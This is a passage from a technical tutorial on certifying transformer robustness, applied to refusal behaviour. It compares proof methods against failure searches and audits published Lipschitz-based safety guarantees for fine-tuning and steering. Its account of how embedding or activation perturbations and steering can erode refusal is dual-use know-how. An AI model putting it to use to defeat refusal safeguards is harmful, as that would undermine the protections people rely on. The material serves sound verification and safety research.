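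Activation states that no prompt can produce make a bound loose only if the guarantee concerns prompts. Someone who runs an open-weight model can add vectors to its activations directly, so a guarantee that covers this must include those states in the perturbation set. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same.

### Bracketing the true radius

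These checks suggest where a bound is loose, but they don't show how loose it is overall. For that, we can trap the true radius between a proof and a search:

certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ smallest radius at which a search finds a failure

The left side holds because the proof excludes every failure within the certified radius. The right side holds because a single failure at some distance shows that the property doesn't hold everywhere within that distance. Both sides have to use the same model, property, norm and place of perturbation. If the search finds a failure inside the certified radius, the proof or the code has a mistake.

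For the toy model, the property is that "I" stays ahead of "Sure". It starts 1 nat ahead, and the head has a spectral norm of 3. *WARP* (2026), a method for correcting the errors of transformer text classifiers, certifies a radius equal to the lead divided by twice the product of the norms, which here is 1/(2 × 3) = 0.17. For a gap between two logits, dividing by √2 instead of 2 is enough, which gives the earlier radius of 0.24. A crude search that only shrinks h towards zero finds the first tie at distance 1, which is an upper bound on the radius. The true radius is 0.71. A tighter calculation raises the lower bound, and a search in the right direction reduces the upper bound to 0.71.

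Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, apply this test to small networks with simple skills, such as recognising whether an input has more opening than closing quotation marks. They edit each network to remove one skill while keeping another, then try to prove that both effects hold for every input in a region. For the smallest networks they use an exact solver, which either proves a claim or returns a counterexample.

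The exact solver can't handle the exponentials and divisions in a standard transformer, so Uddin and colleagues switched to CROWN for a transformer with two layers, four attention heads and a width of 64. The perturbation could change all 448 numbers in the input embeddings. They used a gradient-based search to find the upper ends.

| Claim about the edited transformer | Certified radius | Smallest failure found | Ratio |
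|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A stays removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| Skill B is preserved, first claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 | 6.3 |
| Skill B is preserved, second claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 | 10.2 |

Uddin and colleagues attribute the gaps to looseness in the proof, but a weak search would also widen them, so the ratios are upper limits on the looseness. The first certified radius is at most 3.3 times too small and could be nearly exact.

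On a network with two inputs and 16 hidden units, CROWN gave the same radii as the exact solver, including 0.0996 for both claims about skill B. This agreement is a good test of the code, but it doesn't show that CROWN is equally tight on the transformer.

The exact solver can also detect real fragility. When Uddin and colleagues removed skill A from the two-input network by steering, the radius for skill B fell from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at one strength and to 0.0656 at four times that strength. Because the solver finds the true radius to within a small tolerance, the fall means that the edited network is easier to disrupt, not that the proof is looser.

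Exact answers take too long to compute even for very small models. With noise in the embeddings, the solver took 230 seconds for a one-head transformer of width 8 that reads six tokens, and it exceeded the 300-second limit at width 12.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure gives no upper end, and it doesn't show that the proof is loose, because the failure may be hard to find. Uddin and colleagues built an edited network that passed tests at all 40,401 points of a grid, although skill A survived in a band 0.0006 wide between the points. They also trained 160 networks with four or five inputs and found three that passed every test even though skill A survived the edit. In each of the three, skill A survived in less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

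They prove that no fixed procedure that checks only a finite number of outputs can avoid this problem. Any finite set of test points leaves a gap, and three hidden units are enough to build a spike that is zero at every test point and positive somewhere in the gap. The edited network then passes every test but still has the skill.

The result doesn't cover random tests or methods that inspect the weights. A tall, narrow spike requires a steep slope, so a Lipschitz bound limits the height of any spike between test points. Tests and norms together can therefore produce a proof, but the number of test points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten points along each of 448 dimensions would require 10⁴⁴⁸ tests.

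For refusal, the property to bracket is ℓ_R > 0, or a stricter threshold. It depends only on the logits at the first response position, so it is precise enough for both a proof and a search. Uddin and colleagues note that real harmful capabilities lack such a precise definition, so a bracket around ℓ_R covers only the opening of the response, not the harm in the rest of it.

### When the failure is real

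Refusal responds to changes inside the model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering for ordinary traits measurably shifted refusal behaviour in all six open models tested, typically by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful requests. A near-zero lower bound on refusal probability may therefore partly reflect real sensitivity in the model.

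Once a search finds a failure at some radius, no valid certificate can cover that radius, even with tighter norms, better bound propagation or more computing time. In the transformer of Uddin and colleagues, the smallest change of one token moves the embeddings by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removing skill A. The search found failures of every claim at radii of 0.03 to 0.1, so no proof method could certify any of the claims over a ball large enough to contain that token swap.

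A smaller region might still work. The failures in the large ball are vectors that may not correspond to any text, so a certificate can instead cover a small ball around each possible prompt and leave out the space between them. Uddin and colleagues used a region that includes this space, for a simplified transformer of width 8 with a six-token input. The exact solver ran out of time when it had to treat each token as a separate choice, so they let each position hold any weighted mixture of token embeddings. The resulting region contains every token sequence and the space between them. With noise added to the embeddings, the solver certified a radius of 0.016 for removing skill A and 0.013 for preserving skill B.

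If the region of shifts can't be made smaller, the model has to change. Suppose a model starts with P_R = 0.99, so that ℓ_R = 4.6, and a shift of length 4 brings ℓ_R to zero. Then no proof can guarantee P_R above one half for all shifts of length up to 5. The log-odds fall by an average of 1.15 nats per unit of distance in that direction. If retraining left this rate unchanged, the model would have to start with ℓ_R above 5.75, or P_R above 0.997, to keep P_R above one half at length 5 in that direction alone. The proof and the search would then have to be rerun on the new weights, because retraining could have allowed a shorter shift in another direction to bring ℓ_R to zero.

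## Tightening the bound

We can certify a larger radius by replacing the product of layer norms with a proof that tracks more closely how a change passes through the existing model. We can also train a different model whose layers can't amplify changes much, so that even a simple proof gives a useful radius.

Bound propagation is the main tool for an existing model. It works well on simple networks, but attention makes its bounds loose, and most recent work is about tightening them.

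### Bound propagation on one neuron

Suppose the lead of "I" over "Sure" depends on a single number x through one ReLU, the activation function that returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

lead = 3 + x − 2 ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 2

The lead of "I" is 2 at x = −1, rises to 3 at x = 0 and falls to 1 at x = 2, so it is always at least 1.

If we bound each term separately, the smallest x is −1 and the largest ReLU(x) is 2, so the lead is at least 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, although no single x produces both extremes. The Lipschitz rules also give −2. The lead is 2.5 at the midpoint of the interval, its Lipschitz bound is 1 + 2 = 3, and x can move at most 1.5 from the midpoint, so the lead is at least 2.5 − 3 × 1.5 = −2.

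Bound propagation encloses the ReLU between two straight lines that are valid on the interval. The upper line joins the curve's endpoints, (−1, 0) and (2, 2):

ReLU(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 1)

Substituting this line into the lead gives

lead ≥ 3 + x − (4/3)(x + 1) = 5/3 − x/3

The right side is smallest at x = 2, where it equals 1, which is the true minimum. This bound is tighter because the two terms in x partly cancel before we take the worst case.

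An upper limit on the lead requires a line below the ReLU. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but some give a tighter limit than others. The limit is 5 for α = 0, 4 for α = 1, and 3, the true maximum, for α = ½. CROWN chooses α by a fixed rule, and a later version called α-CROWN searches for the best value. The search can't make the proof invalid, because every α in this range gives a true bound.

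In a deep network, we start from the lead at the output and work back to the input layer by layer, substituting linear bounds. This gives a linear lower bound a·x + c on the lead, whose minimum over a ball of radius ρ around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ρ‖a‖.

To draw the lines, we need the interval that each neuron's input can cover. On the interval from −1 to 2, the upper line is at most 0.67 above the ReLU. On the interval from −10 to 20, it can be 6.7 above. Loose intervals in early layers therefore produce looser lines in later ones, and the error compounds with depth.

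### Products and softmax

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both can change with the prompt. To bound a product of two variables, we need planes instead of lines. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two planes above the product qk are

q − k + 1 and −q + k + 1

When q = k = 0, the product is 0 but both planes equal 1. An attention score in GPT-2 small is a sum of 64 such products, and each adds its own error.

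*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves an earlier method that always uses the first of these planes. The lower of two planes A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so finding a good plane becomes the familiar problem of choosing a line below a ReLU. Replacing ReLU(A − B) with α(A − B) gives (1 − α)A + αB, which is a valid upper bound for every α between 0 and 1. A fast version of the method sets α to 0 or 1 for each product, and a slow version searches for the best values.

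Liu and colleagues tested both versions on classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and allowed the embedding of one word to move. On one-layer models, the results differed little from the earlier method's. On six-layer models, the slow version certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's, and the fast version up to 1.8 times. For six-layer models trained on film reviews, the earlier method took an average of 11 seconds per problem, the fast version 13 seconds, and the slow version 16 minutes. The models with one to six layers use a simplified normalisation that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the results don't cover the normalisation in chat models.

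Softmax causes a different kind of looseness. Attention weights add up to 1, but separate intervals for each weight ignore this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights:

- The first weight is between 0.5 and 0.7.
- The second is between 0.3 and 0.5.
- The third is between 0.2 and 0.4.

The three weights sum to 1, and so do their lower limits, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first token therefore always gets the most attention. The intervals taken separately would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5, but the third is at least 0.2, so the total would then be at least 1.2.

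### Certifying a whole attention head

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, bounds a whole attention head at once instead of one operation at a time. Along a fixed direction, a head's output is a weighted average

Σ_j exp(s_j) h_j / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where s_j is the attention score of token j, and h_j is the token's value along that direction. The query comes from the position where the head writes its output.

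If the query is fixed, we can compute the worst case exactly. The average exceeds a number λ only if

Σ_j exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0

Each term depends on only one token, so we can maximise the terms separately and add the maxima. Repeating this for different values of λ finds the largest output the head can produce. For GPT-2 small, this took a median of 0.13 seconds per case.

The same method gives exact answers when each position has a list of possible tokens. If the query token can also change, we repeat the calculation for each query candidate. A 20-token prompt with ten candidates per position has 10²⁰ versions, but the calculation needs only about 1,900 attention scores. This applies directly to heads in the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token and position. In later layers, one substitution can change many of a head's input vectors.

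The problem becomes much harder when the query and the other tokens can all move continuously. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens if each coordinate can move within its own interval, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range when the score between the two tokens can vary by between 1.12 and 2, so any efficient method will be loose on some heads.

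For this harder case, Ataei uses semidefinite programming, which is optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. One matrix holds the token shifts, the attention weights and all their pairwise products, and it meets this condition for any real input. A solver then finds the largest output over all matrices that meet the condition and several limits on the scores and weights. Every real input corresponds to one of these matrices, so the result is a valid upper bound.

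The matrix links the attention a token receives to the value the head reads from it. If a shift raises a token's score but lowers its value, bounding the two separately would combine the highest score with the highest value, although no input can produce both.

Solvers return approximate answers, so their output doesn't by itself prove a bound. In a preliminary run on small artificial heads, 230 of 60,154 problems had a supposed upper bound from the solver that was lower than an output the head could reach. Ataei therefore uses the solver's answer to compute a corrected bound that allows for rounding.

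Ataei compared this certificate with CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using the first five tokens of five short prompts. Each head's input vectors could move by a set percentage of their length. The table gives the median amount by which each bound exceeds the worst case, as a percentage of the output's full range. When the query varies, the exact worst case is unknown, so the comparison uses the worst output a search found.

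| Query | Allowed movement | Ataei's certificate | α-CROWN | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Fixed | 2% | 4.8% | 19.9% | 25.5% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| Varying | 1% | 9.8% | 172% | 217% |

With a fixed query, CROWN's excess was typically 4.4 to 4.7 times the certificate's, and α-CROWN's was 3.8 to 4.0 times. With a varying query, CROWN's ratio rose from 7.8 at the smallest movement to 22 at the largest. Giving α-CROWN up to 500 search steps instead of 20 changed its median ratio by less than 0.1%.

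More searching doesn't help because bounding each operation separately adds up worst cases that can't occur together. For example, in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the squares of the coordinates add up to at most 1, but each square can reach 1 on its own, so bounding them separately gives d. The variance calculation in LayerNorm has this structure, and Ataei shows that a coordinate-by-coordinate bound overestimates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small.

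The certificate is much slower than CROWN, which took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case. The certificate took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. With a varying query, the median rose to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for 13. A 1,000-token prompt would need a matrix with about 193,000 rows, which would take up roughly 300 gigabytes in double precision. Ataei describes a sparser version whose size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but hasn't measured how much accuracy it loses.

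For refusal, we could use the difference between the output head's rows for "I" and "Sure" as the direction. The certificate would then bound the attention head's direct contribution to the gap between the two tokens' logits, if we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed. It would not cover the attention head's effect on later layers.

Bound propagation loses the most tightness in those later layers. Ataei also followed a change through one full layer of GPT-2 small to a head in the next, and looked only at the curved part of the response, which is what remains after subtracting the linear part. The theory predicts that bounding each operation separately overestimates this part by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted.

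### From one head to the next token

Zhang and colleagues describe the possible values of each token's vector with polynomials instead of linear functions. Suppose q and k both equal an unknown number x between −1 and 1. Bounding q and k separately only shows that their product lies between −1 and 1. Writing the product as the polynomial x² shows that it lies between 0 and 1. The polynomials for all tokens share the same unknowns, so changes that cancel in the model also cancel in the proof.

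Multiplying polynomials produces more terms at every layer, and soon there are too many to manage. To reach later layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier ones by their slopes at the original input, then add a remainder to cover the curvature and the slopes they leave out.

The following table shows how often a head's most-attended token was certified to stay the same when every coordinate of every token's embedding could move by the amount shown. The "no failure found" column gives the share of cases in which a search found no change that altered the most-attended token.

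| Model and layer | Allowed movement | Certified | No failure found | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |

The first-layer result is proven. The second-layer results are called "certified", but they rely on a remainder that Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor, which is 2 for their tests of GPT-2's output. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling can miss the worst case. They also give a formula for a proven remainder, which in a small four-layer transformer was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

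They also tested whether GPT-2 small's most likely next token stays the same when each coordinate can move by 0.002. It stayed ahead of the other tokens in the original top 20 for 45 of 50 inputs, but ahead of the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for only 20. A bound on refusal probability has to include the whole vocabulary, because any token outside the refusal set can take probability away from refusal.

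Even these changes are smaller than a single token swap. According to Zhang and colleagues, movements of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the size of the nearest token swap.

### Using an explanation of the model

Another way to improve a proof is to work out how the model does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

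With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, checking every input takes 16.8 million runs. If we know that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, we can instead check that each number draws more attention than every smaller one, which involves only 2,016 pairs, and that the model copies each number correctly. We still have to bound whatever this explanation leaves out, such as the small amount of attention that goes to the other numbers.

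Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They also found that many small errors with no apparent structure can compound, which loosens the bounds from short proofs. The approach takes a lot of human work because it relies on what Zhang and colleagues call "hand-crafted invariants". A similar proof about refusal would need an explanation of how a chat model recognises a harmful request, precise enough to check against the weights.

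### Training for a small bound

If we train a network to have small layer norms, the simple product of norms can beat bound propagation. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, retrained image classifiers this way and compared several methods of certifying them. One network had 2.47 million parameters and classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The allowed change to each image had length up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

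| Method | Images certified | Time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 seconds per image |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% | 1.2 seconds in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 seconds per image |

An attack showed that no valid method could certify more than 72.5% of the images.

α-CROWN did badly here partly because it gives each neuron its own interval, which amounts to enclosing a ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its corners are 55 times as far away.

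SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the usual lines but adjusts their height to fit the ball. Consider −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) when the vector (x₁, x₂) has length at most 1. The usual upper line for each ReLU is ½(x + 1), which gives the lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1. Its minimum over the ball is −1.71. Chiu and colleagues show that on the ball we can replace the constant −1 with −0.71, which raises the minimum to −1.41, the true minimum of the function.

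This adjustment is derived from semidefinite programming but doesn't require solving a large matrix problem for each image. None of the networks tested contains attention. On the smallest, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images, compared with 53% for a full semidefinite method and an upper limit of 54%. But the full method took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for all the larger networks.

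A stricter approach is to design every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. An orthogonal matrix, for example, has a constant of 1 because it doesn't change the lengths of vectors. If residual connections take a weighted average, as in the norm-limited transformer described earlier, the product of the layers' constants stays at most 1 however many layers we stack.

In the earlier example with L = 1 for all 64 sub-layers, the certified radius at the input was 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. It would be 3.1 if every layer before the output head, including any residual connection, had a bound of 1.

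Dot-product attention doesn't fit this design because it has no global Lipschitz constant. LipsFormer, a transformer for images, replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the query and the key but not on their lengths. LipNeXt, an image model with a Lipschitz bound of 1, drops attention and scales to a billion parameters. Results for language are less encouraging so far, since the 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound of 10 lost almost half of its next-token accuracy.

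A small bound also limits how differently a model can respond to similar prompts. "How do I kill a process?" is an ordinary computing question, but changing "process" to "person" makes the request harmful. Suppose the embeddings of these two words are 1 apart. If the bound for the layers before the output head is 1 and D_R = 1.5, the refusal log-odds for the two prompts can differ by at most 1.5. If the model refuses the harmful prompt with probability 0.68, it must refuse the harmless one with probability at least 0.32.

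For the model to refuse one request with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, their log-odds of refusal would have to differ by 9.2, so their embeddings would have to be at least 6.1 apart. A useful model of this kind would therefore have to place words far apart when swapping them can make a request harmful, and keep synonyms close together so that the certificate covers them.

### Model sizes and refusal

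None of the four papers on bound propagation and its alternatives tests refusal, and the largest models they test are far smaller than most chat models.

| Work | Largest model tested | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Image network with 2.47 million parameters | The predicted label |
| Liu and colleagues | Text classifiers with up to six layers | The predicted label |
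| Ataei | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | The output of one attention head |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | A head's most-attended token in the second layer |

Zhang and colleagues' next-token test on GPT-2 small is the closest to a test of refusal. For a chat model whose most likely first token is "I", the same test would check whether greedy decoding still begins with "I" after a small change to the embeddings.

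Computation time is a serious obstacle to running that test on a chat model. The second-layer attention test took about 22 seconds per input on GPT-2 small and 2,700 seconds (45 minutes) on GPT-2 medium, roughly 120 times as long for a model with three times as many parameters. The inputs were only eight tokens long, which is shorter than many chat prompts even before the template adds its markers.

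## Checking a published safety guarantee that rests on a Lipschitz constant

Tight proofs like these have not reached chat models, but papers about such models still state safety guarantees. Many have the form

|S(θ′) − S(θ)| ≤ L ‖θ′ − θ‖

where θ is the model's weights, θ′ is the weights after an update, and S is a measure of safety, such as the average refusal probability. The guarantee is only as good as the Lipschitz constant L. A reader should first ask whether the researchers computed L, estimated it from samples or assumed that it exists, and then over what region it holds. The remaining questions are what number comes out, and whether that number excludes anything.

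### Constants that researchers assume

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study fine-tuning that keeps the weights within a distance ε of a safety-trained model. They measure safety by a gap G, which is the model's average log-loss on safety data minus the lowest achievable loss. Their theorem is

G(after) ≤ L_s ε + G(before)

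The guarantee assumes that there exists a constant L_s such that, within this distance, the average log-probability of the safety data changes by at most L_s times the distance moved. The theorem follows almost immediately, because the assumption already limits the change.

The assumption that L_s exists is weak. If a model's loss varies smoothly with its weights, the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant on any ball of weights. This is true even of a model that stops refusing after a tiny update, though its L_s is very large.

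When a paper doesn't give a value for its Lipschitz constant L_s, we can calculate how small L_s would have to be for the guarantee to be useful. If every response in the safety data is a refusal, the average refusal probability on those prompts is at least e^(−G). Suppose G starts at zero and each of 7 billion weights changes by 0.0001, for a total distance of 8.4. The bound then guarantees an average refusal probability of 0.9 only if L_s is at most about 0.0126. If L_s is 1, the guaranteed average is only 0.0002. Chen and colleagues don't estimate L_s, so we can't tell whether it is small enough.

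The theorem still gives a reason to keep updates small, because for a given starting model, the limit on lost safety shrinks as ε shrinks. In the paper's experiments on Llama-2-7B, a stronger penalty on distance left a smaller gap, which is consistent with the theorem. But the "safety" data were Orca, a set of general instructions such as summarisation and reasoning tasks, so the experiments didn't test refusal.

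We can't use the theorem to determine how small an update has to be, or which of two models tolerates larger updates, because each model has its own L_s. The theorem also doesn't show that large updates do harm, since it gives only an upper bound on the damage.

We can sometimes recover a missing constant from the proof. Another theorem in the same paper covers fine-tuning that mixes in safety data with a weight λ. Its big-O bound hides the constants, but the proof gives the first term as 2C/λ, where C bounds the log-probability of a reply. The assumption as printed, log P ≤ C, holds for every model with C = 0, but the proof requires a lower bound on log P.

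Gemma 2's soft-capping keeps every token's probability above about 3 × 10⁻³², so the log-probability of a 100-token reply is at least −7,260. With λ = 1, the first term of the theorem's bound alone is about 14,500 nats. A model that picked every token uniformly at random would have a gap of at most 1,245 nats, so the theorem wouldn't exclude even that model.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, also keep updates small, but they rest their safety claim on measurements. They retrain a reasoning model to be safer, and at every step they pull its weights back towards their starting values:

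θ_new = θ + α g − αλ(θ − θ_start)

Here g is the update direction, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. If g is never longer than M and αλ is at most 1, the weights never move further than M/λ from the start. We would still need a Lipschitz constant to turn this into a limit on how much safety can change. The starting model here is the less safe one, so such a limit would restrict how much safer it could become.

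Latif and colleagues state that their unsafe rate depends on the judge, the prompts, the inference mode and the decoding settings. They used the same automated judge for training and evaluation, and they leave open whether an independent judge would find the same gains.

### A constant computed in part

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) copies each layer of a transformer into a separate program and records the copy's largest error on a set of prompts. A theorem that Andric verified with the proof checker Lean 4 bounds the whole copy's error by multiplying each layer's error by the Lipschitz bounds of all later layers and adding up the results. The theorem is sound, but it requires a limit on each layer's error that holds for every input. For TinyLlama, Andric instead uses the largest errors on ten short prompts totaling 251 tokens.

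Andric treats the Lipschitz property "as a modeling assumption" and supports it with calculated bounds for five of TinyLlama's 22 layers. The attention bounds come from the weight norms. For the feed-forward part, verification software certified constants of about 1,100 to 1,900, but only within a ball of radius 1. TinyLlama has a width of 2,048, so its normalised vectors have a length of about 45 before any gain is applied. The ball therefore covers only a small part of the space they occupy.

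The resulting bounds for these five whole layers range from 160,000 to 600,000. If the bounds for the other 17 layers are also at least 160,000, they would allow an error of 0.002 in the first layer to grow to 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ by the last. The largest error Andric observed after putting the copies into the model was 2.13. Andric acknowledges that the bounds are loose and that the certificates give evidence about the recorded prompts but don't guarantee anything about future inputs.

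Measured and proven constants can be far apart, as one of Andric's experiments on refusal shows. Multiplying the output of one feed-forward step by 0.33 raised TinyLlama's refusals of harmful prompts from 0 to 3 out of 12, according to a keyword test, and the model still answered the harmless prompts. This edit changed the layer's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23, about ten times as much.

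Multiplying the bounds of 160,000 for each of the six layers after the edited one gives a bound of about 10³¹ on their combined amplification. The measurement shows that any valid Lipschitz constant for these six layers is at least 9.9, but the true constant could be far higher.

### A constant computed over two layers

The Lipschitz constant L is much easier to calculate when the certified path is short. *WARP* corrects a text classifier by changing the layer just before the final one, then certifies how far that layer's input can move without changing the label. The path contains only two matrices and an activation function with a slope of at most 1, so L is the product of the two matrices' spectral norms. Anyone with the weights can recompute L, and it holds for every input to the layer.

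As in the toy model, the certified radius is the lead divided by 2L. The paper's limit on how fast the lead can change omits a factor of √2, but dividing by 2 is enough to make up for it.

The researchers then drew 1,000 random shifts at each of several increasing radii and recorded the radius at which the label first changed. In SST-2, a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in RTE, it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

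| Test and model | Median certified radius | Median multiple of the radius at first label change |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.211 | 25 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.016 | 400 |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 0.305 | 25 |
| RTE, BERT | 0.028 | 250 |

These multiples probably overstate how loose the certificate is, because random shifts rarely point in the worst direction. If the lead changes roughly linearly with the layer's 768 inputs, the first label change among 1,000 random shifts would typically occur at about 8.5 times the true radius. A multiple of 25 could therefore mean that the true radius is only about three times the certified one.

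The certificate rules out label changes caused by small shifts in one layer's input, but it provides little assurance against attacks on the text itself. For DistilBERT on SST-2, only 5 of 1,207 adversarial texts came within 20 certified radii of a repaired example.

### Choosing a steering strength from a limit

Instead of bounding the effect of a given change, we can choose the largest acceptable effect and solve for the size of the change. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, do this to make models reason more briefly. They add a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength γ, to a hidden state. They want to limit the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering, a measure of difference that is zero when the two distributions are equal. Their bound simplifies to

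KL ≤ ¼ (aγ + ½Lγ²)²

Here a is the initial rate at which the logits change as γ grows, and L limits how quickly that rate can change. If a and L are correct for the given hidden state, this is a proven limit. Azizi and colleagues set the largest acceptable KL divergence to 0.001 and solve for γ.

The limit is approximate because the paper estimates a and L from 50 hidden states, using the median for a and the 95th percentile for L. About half of those states therefore have a larger a than the formula assumes. Where a is twice the median and the curvature is negligible, the bound on the KL divergence is 0.004 instead of the intended 0.001. The proof also covers only a single shift of one hidden state, but the method steers every generated token, and the altered states affect later tokens through attention.

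An exact limit of 0.001 on the per-token KL divergence would be useful for refusal. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2), the probability of opening with a refusal could change by at most 0.022. But over 1,000 tokens the KL limits add up to 1, which allows the probability of a full refusal to change by up to 0.71.

In the experiments, steering cut one 7-billion-parameter model's average reasoning length on a set of maths problems from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, with almost no change in accuracy. The calculated strength was close to the point where accuracy began to fall, so the formula may be a good way to pick a starting value, though the paper doesn't test refusal.

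### Why samples can't provide the constant

The steepest slope in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the sample may miss steeper regions. The median or a percentile of the sampled slopes is usually lower still. *LAWS* proves the lower bound for a single pair of inputs to a language model. If their embeddings are r apart and their outputs are Δ apart, the constant is at least Δ/r.

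If the estimated Lipschitz constant is below the true one, the certified radius is too large. Suppose the refusal log-odds start at 4.6, the steepest slope in the sample is 2 and the true constant is 10. Using the sample slope gives a radius of 4.6/2 = 2.3, but the true constant only guarantees refusal up to 4.6/10 = 0.46. A shift of length 1 could therefore end the refusal despite being well within the certified radius.

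A single sampled pair whose ratio exceeds the claimed constant disproves it. Samples can also limit how often large values occur. If 50 hidden states are a random sample of those the model will produce, we can say with 99% confidence that at most 8.8% of future states will exceed the largest value in the sample, but an attacker can deliberately look for those states.

*LAWS* derives its constant from the weights but notes that this constant can grow exponentially with depth, and recommends "empirical calibration" of the radius in production systems. The proof doesn't cover a radius chosen this way. The paper also states its bound for any two token sequences, using only the distance between the first tokens that differ. But the proof accounts only for the effect of that first differing token, so it doesn't cover sequences that also differ later.

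The main guarantee in *LAWS* is that an approximation that uses less compute stays within a tolerance of the full model on every input. The tolerance must exceed twice the Lipschitz constant times the largest distance between two token embeddings. If the constant is 10¹⁹ and that distance is 1, the tolerance must exceed 2 × 10¹⁹, so an approximation that gave the same answer to every query would satisfy the guarantee.

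### A checklist

1. **Find where the constant comes from.** "There exists" means that the researchers assumed it. A maximum, median or percentile over prompts is an estimate. If there is a formula in terms of the weights, recompute it.
2. **Write down the region and the norm.** Check that the researchers measured the size of the change on the same kind of inputs for which they claim safety.
3. **Look for approximations in the proof.** Every "≈" needs its own error bound.
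4. **Put in the numbers.** If the constant is missing, solve for the largest value that would make the guarantee useful, then check whether a few samples already exceed it.
5. **Convert the result to a refusal probability.** Then ask whether a model that never refuses would also satisfy the bound.

### A worked verdict

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) study models that train on data they generate themselves. Over 500 training steps without a safeguard, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 99% to 70%. To prevent this, they identify a "safety circuit", the internal features that contribute most to refusal (fewer than 2% of the total), and penalise changes to it. Their theorem states that if this penalty is at most ε, the average refusal probability on harmful prompts changes by at most C√ε. They call this a "formal guarantee of safety preservation",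 conditional on the penalty staying small.

The theorem assumes a limit on how far the features move when the weights change. The proof also requires a limit on how much refusal changes when the features move, and it assumes this one too, with the words "there exists a constant". The paper gives no value for C or ε.

The penalty is an average over reference prompts, but the theorem covers harmful prompts, so a small change on the reference prompts doesn't guarantee a small change on the harmful ones. The theorem also covers only the average refusal probability, so one of 520 prompts could go from certain refusal to certain compliance while the average fell by about 0.002.

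**The proof approximates refusal probability as a function of the circuit's features alone.** The other 98% of features can still change, and if any of them affects refusal, the refusal probability could fall even when ε = 0. Other features probably do affect refusal, because a small Llama model still refused 48.7% of the time, down from 96.2%, after Liu and colleagues switched off the circuit.

If the approximation were exact and the prompts matched, the proof would work without a Lipschitz constant. The refusal probability lies between 0 and 1, so its average can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new feature distributions, which is at most √(ε/2). For ε = 0.02, the average refusal probability could fall by at most 0.1.

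The proof doesn't give a numerical bound, because it defines C as the unknown constant times the largest feature value times the square root of half the circuit size. For illustration, if the constant were 0.25, the largest feature value 10 and the circuit size 1,000 features, C would be about 56. The bound would then rule out a fall from 0.99 to zero only if ε were below about 0.0003.

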